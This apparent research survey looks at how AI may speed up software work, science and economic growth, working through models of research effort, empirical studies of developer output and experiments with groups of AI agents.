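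In the San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Google DeepMind's materials system GNoME suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people had known, which is like labeling many of the doors, but researchers still have to find out which materials are useful. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones expects much larger speedups in mathematics and software than in drug development.

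### The work of directing and checking AI

Some human steps exist only because AI does the others. Someone has to tell the AI what to make, divide the job into pieces, check the results and correct the mistakes. Jacky Liang, in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that all of this effort grows in proportion to the size of the job:

human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

E is the number of decisions in the job, and ν is the share of them that the AI can't predict from what it already knows. The other terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better AI reduces the terms in brackets, but a job with twice as many decisions still takes twice the human effort.

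In Liang's simulations, people had to specify 30% of the decisions. A more capable AI that caught most of its own errors reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. These results follow from the numbers Liang chose, not from measurements of people at work.

Long jobs are hard to leave unchecked because small errors add up. If an AI has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps without a mistake.

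Speedups can be large even under the proportional rule. If people had to settle only one decision in a thousand and could skip checking the rest, doubling the size of a job would still double the human effort, but each person could direct an enormous amount of work. The speedup depends on how small the numbers in brackets can become.

Liang also lists ways the rule could fail. Automated tests and mathematical proofs can check some work without a person. One broad instruction can settle many smaller decisions. An AI might learn what its user wants during a job and need less and less guidance, which Liang considers the most likely way for the rule to fail. Current AI agents can keep notes on a job, but they don't retrain themselves while doing it.

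### What happened at one software company

Software is the best place to test these arguments, because programmers leave detailed records of each stage of their work. They usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

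He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

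AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Two other methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

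The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. It coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of them, 21% instead of 39%.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, across many projects, developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's. This may be because programmers give agents simpler tasks.

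Less human review did not lead developers to undo a larger share of changes. That could mean much of the old review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers do the job well enough. But some faults take months to appear, and the study couldn't measure how easy the new code will be to maintain.

The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on mature projects.

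### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is only part of a program. Demirer and colleagues followed the later stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

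| Measure of work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The study's main comparison, 180% more commits against 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. Agents that work alone can't publish releases, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, which is still far above 30%. Counting releases also leaves out any improvement in what each release contains.

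Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort would explain the pattern. If both matter equally at the start (w = 0.5), even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%. They also checked whether developers adopted AI when they were getting busier anyway. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if busy periods explained that entire rise, they could account for only a small part of the increase with AI agents.

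Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for free software. Releases of new apps increased on most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. MIT Sloan reports that neither downloads nor user reviews rose in step with releases.

A growing share of new apps found almost no users. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones. Users also have limited time for apps each day, so developers who make twice as many apps can't expect twice the use. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where more code may be most useful.

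The GitHub measurements end in December 2025, so they don't cover the models released since, which could make a large difference. Among developers who adopted Claude Code early, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute growing gains mainly to better models, whereas He and colleagues found that gains grew with use but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. If better models are the main reason, the 30% figure will soon be out of date.

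### From companies to the whole economy

The effect shrinks again when researchers count everyone who writes code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognizes AI-written code to examine the work of 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%. That increase is much smaller than those for GitHub's AI adopters, partly because it measures the effect of typical use rather than the adoption of the newest agents.

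Company profits are a poor guide to AI's effect on output, because a company can produce more and earn less if its tools cost too much, or if its competitors get the same tools and prices fall. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. AI spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

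Even a large improvement in one industry would barely raise national productivity. Suppose an industry that makes up 3% of the economy raises its output by 30% without using more labour or equipment. Total output rises by about 0.9%. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, so that gain equals less than six months of ordinary growth. If it were spread over five years, statisticians would struggle to distinguish it from the effects of other changes in that period.

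The same problem arose with earlier computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the spread of computers had barely shown up in productivity statistics. He and colleagues cite research showing that computers raised productivity once companies reorganized their work and trained people in new skills. Today's weak national productivity figures could reflect a similar delay with AI, or an effect that is small and will stay small.

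Benjamin Jones adds a limit that reorganization can't remove. Even if AI made research on software and solar cells ten times as fast, overall productivity would depend heavily on the areas where progress stayed slow. He calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Still, he notes that a modest rise in productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would make people about 47 times as productive after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

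### What happens when AI can do the remaining steps

All these limits depend on AI leaving some essential step to people. Many who expect very fast progress reply that these bottlenecks are temporary, because developers will work on whichever step is slowing the work. At the software company, for example, AI went from reviewing a fifth of pull requests to reviewing most of them.

Amdahl's law supports part of this reply. If an AI works 1,000 times as fast as people and does 99% of a job, with people doing the rest, the job gets done about 91 times as fast. If the AI also does the last 1%, the job gets done 1,000 times as fast. Most of that speedup comes from automating the last 1%, so small gains from partial automation are weak evidence about what full automation would do.

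AI may be able to do the last step of a job but still do it slowly. Suppose AI does 99% of a job a thousand times as fast as people and the last 1% only twice as fast. The whole job then goes about 167 times as fast, and the last 1% takes more than four fifths of the time. That step might be an experiment that takes just as long no matter who runs it. In Benjamin Jones's model, replacing researchers with machines that are no more productive for their cost doesn't speed up research at all.

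New human tasks can also appear. Computers transformed calculation in particle physics, yet the economist Bronwyn Hall writes in a discussion of Jones that people still do a large share of the important research tasks. Calculation was only part of physicists' work, and doing it faster made larger experiments possible. New tasks would not cause delays if an AI could take over each one as soon as it appeared.

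In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run if AI, with enough computing power, can do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work through machines. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* has to expand for the economy to keep growing without limit, unless its value rises without limit instead. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. *Supplementary work*, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size without holding back growth.

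Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. They may also keep some supplementary work to themselves, because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Human labour is now something added to computing power, so a shortage of people no longer limits output. Once Q is much larger than H, doubling computing power almost doubles output.

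If AI also does the research, technology improves too, and the economy grows faster than computing power. Restrepo's long-run growth rate is

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, for example, output grows by 30% a year. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it is steady growth and not an explosion.

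This steady growth depends on Restrepo's assumption that the economy does not affect how fast computing power grows. But a richer economy with better technology could build chips and power stations faster. The extra computing power would then raise output and improve technology, which would add still more computing power, and growth could keep accelerating. Whether it would depends on how quickly factories, power plants and mines could expand, even with AI doing all the work.

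## How research effort becomes technological progress

Restrepo's β, which measures rising difficulty, belongs to an equation that economists use to relate research effort to the pace of progress:

growth of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage by which technology improves in a year. S is research effort, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers. A is the current level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity. The constant α is chosen so that the equation matches the past pace of progress. The exponent λ accounts for losses when many researchers work at once, for example when two teams make the same discovery. At λ = 0.75, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

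The last term slows progress. If β is 2.4, doubling A divides the pace by about 5.3, so the same researchers would need more than five years to make the same percentage improvement that used to take one year.

In earlier growth models, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the rate of technological progress. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (1995) rejected this prediction because it didn't fit the history of industrialized economies. In his modified model, research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors such as population growth.

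This follows from the equation. For the pace to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

steady growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / β

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. If research effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but more slowly each year.

### How much harder ideas have become

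The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and his co-authors calculated the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, not by counting people. For chips, they added up the research budgets of more than 35 companies and used each company's patents to estimate how much of its budget went to semiconductors.

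Other fields show the same pattern. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that research effort had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to keep yields rising at the same rate. American life expectancy rose by about two years per decade from 1950, while the research effort behind it grew almost 16-fold.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that research effort on new drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, though yearly approvals showed little trend for most of that time. They warn that counting drugs ignores how important each one is.

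The appendix also estimates β for each field, assuming that progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1). The last column of the table, calculated from β, shows how much more effort a field needs to keep the same percentage growth once its technology has doubled.

| Field | β | Effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
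| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 14 to 84 times |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −1.7 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 3.5 times |

The ranges for crops depend on which spending counts as research on yields. On one measure, cotton research became easier. The figure for the whole economy also depends on the method, and the main paper's estimate is 3.1.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold even though their β is only 0.2, because β measures how much harder research gets with each doubling, and chip density doubled about 21 times in that period. Each doubling raised the effort required by about 15%, which compounds to about 18-fold over 21 doublings. Productivity in the whole economy takes about 55 years to double when it grows at 1.25% a year, but that one doubling makes the next much harder.

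### The calculation behind a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation to calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. They define a century of progress as the progress that would occur in 100 years if research effort kept growing by 4% a year. If productivity grew by 1.25% a year, it would rise about 3.5-fold over that century.

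To fit a century of progress into ten years, technology has to improve ten times as fast, by about 12.5% a year. The pace of improvement rises with research effort only to the power 0.75, so the tenfold pace alone requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort.

The rest of the increase in effort offsets rising difficulty. Effort normally has to grow by 4% a year to hold the pace steady. When technology advances ten times as fast, difficulty also rises ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, effort grows by a factor of 1.4^10, or about 29. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold.

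The 29 is somewhat low, because 4% growth over an ordinary century multiplies effort by about 50, and making the discoveries sooner doesn't make them easier. Using 50 gives a total of nearly 1,100, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1,000 later in the paper. Both totals assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If effort instead climbs steadily from its old level, the equation requires it to rise about 2,700-fold, or roughly 120% a year.

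These numbers are all small compared with the growth they project for AI. Their ten-year projection starts when the total research effort of AI systems equals that of all human researchers. The table shows how much each component grows after that.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train AI | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10-million-fold |
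| Computing power used to run AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10-million-fold | 100-trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, developers can no longer get enough electricity for larger training runs, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year. (One passage gives ten billion for this case, which doesn't match the paper's table.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that productivity would rise about 50-fold in the decade, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation directly gives about 280 years.

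Rising difficulty offsets most of this increase in effort. By the end of the decade, ten million times the effort makes progress about 40 times as fast, whereas progress would be almost 180,000 times as fast if difficulty stayed constant.

### What the result depends on

The value of β hardly affects the 600-fold figure. A higher β would make each improvement harder to find, but it would also mean that past growth in research effort had produced less progress. A "century of progress" would then be a smaller goal, which cancels the added difficulty. A lower λ would raise the requirement. At 0.5, the tenfold pace would take 100 times the effort instead of 21.5 times, and the total would be around 5,000-fold.

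The projected growth in AI research effort matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that when algorithms become ten times as efficient to train, the same chips can run about ten times as many AI researchers. But research they cite in a footnote implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the efficiency of running a model. At that rate, research effort in their conservative case would grow 100,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold, which would still bring more than a century of progress.

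They may also have counted too little, for two reasons. They leave out any gain from AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. And the price of running a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell 500-fold in under three years, which is faster than the footnote's rule suggests.

It is harder to know whether a large amount of AI work equals the same amount of human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year. That is about 150 million people working full time for a year, some fifteen times the number of researchers in the world. Researchers would never have spent those hours on protein shapes, so the estimate doesn't mean that AlphaFold multiplied the world's research effort by fifteen. The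 same problem affects estimates of how much time AI saves programmers.

The equation also treats research as pure thinking, when much of it needs laboratories and people to run the experiments. To include these, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, C has to rise by much more. The paper raises the required increase in C from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, although the formula gives nearly 20,000-fold. Both 10,000 and 20,000 are far below ten million.

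However, this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses, the weak-links formula implies that unlimited thinking with the same laboratories would raise research effort only about 3.3-fold, and progress would go about 2.5 times as fast at first. The elasticity would have to be at least 0.85 for effort to rise a thousandfold. The forecast therefore depends much more on the elasticity than on whether AI effort grows ten-million-fold or a hundred-trillion-fold.

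MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that laboratories would change too. When AI thinking costs almost nothing, it becomes worthwhile to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the best experiments. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, first with people doing the manual work under AI direction and later with robots. These are good arguments for a higher elasticity and a growing P, but the paper doesn't estimate how large either effect would be.

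MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favorable equation, suggested by Trammell, in which AI researchers do the easily divided work first and each extra researcher is less useful than the last. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort would make progress only about 13 times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find. They accept that a decade might then not bring a century of progress. If ideas do get harder to find, with β at 2.4, the decade would bring roughly 35 to 40 years of progress, which is still about four times the usual pace.

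### More papers without more progress

Another objection is that more research may not produce more progress at all. Scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. *Could AI slow science?*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, calls this the "production-progress paradox".

Researchers who measure scientific progress admit that no single measure is reliable, so they use several. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel Prize discoveries from different decades and judged the older ones about as important as the newer ones, despite the growth in funding and staff since. The share of prize-winning discoveries that had been published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that committees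 take longer to recognize them.

Most economists would say this happens because researchers find the easy ideas first. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is the main reason, because new tools keep opening new fields with easy ideas, such as genetics and computer science. They suspect that science has slowed partly because scientists publish so many papers. Scientists can read only a limited number, so when thousands more appear, they stick to famous ones and miss unusual new ideas. Universities also reward frequent publication, which favours safe projects. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress, because a shortage of papers is not what slows it.

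They give further reasons AI could do harm. Scientists rarely check one another's code, and errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. One review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had led to a clinically useful tool. AI can also predict well without explaining anything. A model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits accurately but did not learn the law of gravity behind them.

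The paradox does little to weaken the century-in-a-decade calculation. The equation measures progress by productivity rather than by the number of papers, so the historical estimate of β already includes whatever slowed science in the past, whether hard problems or bad incentives. The calculation would fail if AI made the slowdown worse, for instance by filling journals with errors that other scientists build on. That could happen, but the essay's evidence shows only that careless use of AI produces bad papers, not that AI has slowed science as a whole.

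One published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they describe AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the company heads they criticize predict something very different. The reply answers some of their points better than others. An AI that could read every new paper in a field would not need to stick to the famous ones, and one that checked code well would catch many errors. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that already use AI to look for mistakes in papers. But better AI would not by itself change how universities choose whom to promote, or make a field's human experts understand results they played no part in finding.

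### Research compared with all other work

Forecasts like MacAskill and Moorhouse's treat research as the main way AI will change the world. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs outside research and development (R&D). They agree that automating all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

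Their main evidence is that they can trace little of past growth to research. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 percentage points of that, half of which they attribute to private and public R&D. Research therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Around half came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

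In the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of 10% more R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Even if all growth in total factor productivity came from research, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, more R&D would have only half the effect of more labour.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over ordinary jobs before it takes over research. They judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks, including just one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. An AI with robots that could do those tasks could already do a great many other jobs. This argument is reasonable for fields with laboratories but weaker for mathematics or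 software.

The one-fifth figure probably understates what research has contributed. In standard growth theory, companies keep adding machines per worker over the long run only because technology improves, so part of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to machines also depends on research. A cure for a common cancer would also be worth far more to people than its effect on output per hour suggests. And the figure comes from a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year, so it may not hold if effort grew fivefold every year.

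Their figures show that the century-in-a-decade calculation assumes all technological progress comes from research. Suppose half of it comes from other sources that keep their old pace. In ten years those sources would supply five years' worth of progress, so research would need to supply the other 95, at 19 times its usual pace. The equation then requires about 3,000 times the effort if progress of every kind makes research harder, or up to 100,000 times if only research's own discoveries do. Ten million times the effort would still be enough if thinking can replace laboratories as easily as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

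If it can't, research needs the broad automation that Epoch AI describes. If AI and robots build the laboratories, make the instruments and run the experiments, P in the formula can grow along with C. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly this way, even after it can do all of a researcher's job.

Erdil also has a commercial interest in broad automation. The podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* introduces him as a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. He and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, but not before 2045.

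Broad automation could also be slow to arrive. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It identifies the number of experiments that laboratories can run as the most likely limit on research. It also compares AI with electricity, which did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920, although the first commercial power station opened in 1882. If laboratories and factories took up AI that slowly, the fast decade would start long after AI became able to do research.

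## Research that can be divided among many workers

Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell explains this by comparing research with a factory. An owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but doing the same research twice adds little because a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing.

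In the research equation, λ measures how well research can be divided among many workers. Its value matters most when research effort grows enormously. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, progress speeds up almost 180,000-fold at λ = 0.75, before counting rising difficulty, but it would speed up only about 3,200-fold at λ = 0.5.

### Why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

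Researchers often repeat one another's work because they don't know what others are doing. *MACC* (2026) points out that science rewards those who publish first, which gives researchers a reason to keep unfinished results to themselves. It warns that many AI agents would also waste effort repeating one another's work unless they had a way to share what they were trying. Rival companies keep their research secret too, and better AI would not make them share it.

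Workers who share their results can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents working on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. The agents could see one another's notes and finished attempts. Two of them built the same feature and noticed the overlap only afterwards. One then posted a note claiming its next feature, but the other didn't read it in time and built that feature too. Both duplications happened within 13 minutes, and the second versions didn't improve the best score.

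Coordinating many workers takes time that could have gone into research. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Team leaders reduce the number of conversations, but they spend time leading instead of doing experiments, and information spreads more slowly.

As a research field grows, it may also have to hire less able people. This lowers λ for human researchers but not for AI, because every copy of an AI system is equally capable.

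But copies tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of seeing how to solve a problem. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If all 100 think exactly alike, it stays at 1%. AI copies fall in between, because a language model's output is partly random and operators can give each copy different instructions.

Trammell considers this a severe limitation today. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can change a neural network much more freely than anyone can change a brain.

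*The Novelty Bottleneck* goes further and argues that extra agents don't help at all with new insights, such as inventing a new kind of model, though many agents can share routine AI engineering like tuning settings. This follows from the paper's assumption that insights come one after another. Even if they do, a hundred researchers with different ideas will usually find the next insight sooner than a single researcher would.

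### What λ means in numbers

The table shows how the pace of progress responds to extra research effort at a given level of technology.

| λ | Pace with twice the effort | Pace with 100 times the effort | Effort needed for 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 32 | about 460 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 100 million times |

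The last column is 100^(1/λ), which rises quickly as λ falls. If a company planned for λ = 0.75 but the true value was 0.5, it would need more than 20 times as many AI researchers as it had expected.

Historical growth rates can't show which row is right, because when research effort and technology both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β. Growth of 4% a year in effort and 1.25% in technology fits three pairs equally well: λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4, λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6, and λ = 1 with β = 3.2. But if effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first go 32 times as fast under the first pair, 10 times under the second, and 100 times under the third.

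*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the same problem in a more detailed model of AI research, where the data can pin down λ only in combination with other quantities. To separate λ from β, researchers need cases where effort differs a lot but the technology is the same, such as a small group and a large one starting on the same problem.

The data on effort are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an attempt to estimate the returns to research on language models. The attempt used the number of published papers in the field as a proxy for the number of researchers. If each researcher now publishes more papers without discovering more, this method overstates how much research effort has grown.

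Forecasters therefore have to choose λ partly by judgment. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75. A well-known model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly surpasses people, uses 0.7, and one critic tested it with 0.1. At 0.1, a hundred times the effort would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

### How many years of research fit into a month

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how much depends on this choice. In October 2027 of its main storyline, one company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Simple multiplication gives

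330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years of research in one month

A team of 100 people would need more than 15,000 years to do that much work. Most of the copies are working on inventing superintelligence, and one reader asked why that should take so much effort.

A reply to him was that 330,000 researchers working in parallel might achieve only as much as 100 researchers who each worked 50 times as fast. The copies also think at 57 times human speed, so the month would be worth

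50 × 57 / 12 ≈ 240 years of work by a 100-person team

which the reply rounds to 250. Since 330,000 is 3,300 times 100, a gain of only 50 times corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| λ | Years of work by a 100-person team that fit into the month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,700 |
| 0.75 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 270 |
| 0.25 | 36 |

These figures count the copies' speed in full, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work. They also depend on the team used for comparison. At λ = 0.5, the month would equal only about 86 years of work by a team of 1,000.

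None of the figures includes experiments. In October, the company still has only one month's worth of computing power for testing ideas, no matter how many years of thinking the copies do.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

In the standard equation, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress, however low λ is. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times the effort would make progress a million times as fast. In his July 2026 report, Trammell argues that this is implausible because a project can use only so many researchers at any given time, just as his robot factory could use only so many engineers.

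He calls whatever sets this limit *parallelization technology*. It includes all the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, carry it out at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results. One of his examples is the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make good use of more computing power at once. In his model, the research effort that counts is whichever is smaller, the effort available or the effort that parallelization technology can absorb:

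effective research effort = min(S, P)

Suppose a company expands from 10,000 AI researchers to 10 million, but its tools let at most 100,000 work together usefully. With λ at 0.75, its research would go about 5.6 times as fast, because only the first tenfold increase would help. Without that ceiling, it would go about 178 times as fast.

Trammell shows that a company could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they know earlier results.

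Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways of using them, so past progress is little guide to the limit on how many can be put to use at once. That limit could start to matter when AI automates research and the number of researchers explodes. The pace of progress would then depend on how fast the limit rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
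|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The ceiling has no effect, and the standard forecast holds |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology being researched | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

The last case follows from the research equation, where P replaces S once the available effort S exceeds the ceiling P. If P^λ rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, technology improves by the same percentage every year, no matter how many AI researchers the company adds.

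This changes what forecasters can conclude from past data. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, both Trammell's model and the standard one predict that AI research on a fixed stock of computers won't explode. If algorithms have improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's still allows any of the three outcomes.

Trammell expects the limit on how many researchers can work together to rise when AIs replace humans. He thinks this could be a large one-time jump, because copies of an AI can share what they know. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a rival company. And each one could become better at choosing which experiments to run, which would speed up research without adding copies.

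He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for it, and especially to using that evidence to forecast its timing. He doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is or how quickly it rises, though. If a billion AI researchers could work together usefully, the ceiling would hardly matter for years.

Trammell proposes measuring how well research can be divided by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun that METR used, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The analysis would need to account for larger groups reaching the harder improvements sooner, since the resulting slowdown could look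 like poor teamwork.

His longer paper suggests another test that uses past improvements to NanoGPT training. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If one helps only once the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Small versions of this experiment already exist. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one on a task called nanochat-autoresearch. On AHC014, a programming contest problem, they raised the average best score by 21%, but the score rose by only 1.2% during the second half of their budget.

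Letting the agents communicate did not stop their progress from levelling off. Having them periodically discard the history of their work helped more. On another task, a team that did this finished 15% ahead of agents working separately. Some of the limit therefore came from how the agents used their memory, which developers can change.

In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), groups of one, three, five and seven agents looked for gaps in existing research. The average quality score was highest with three agents, at 3.39, compared with 2.97 for one and 3.19 for seven. Using seven agents instead of three brought no visible benefit, but the test covered only ten tasks, so the differences could be due to chance.

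*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared groups of 10 and 20 agents that could help one another at no loss to themselves. Total output usually rose with more agents, but efficiency per agent always fell. It dropped from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3, and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may cooperate better.

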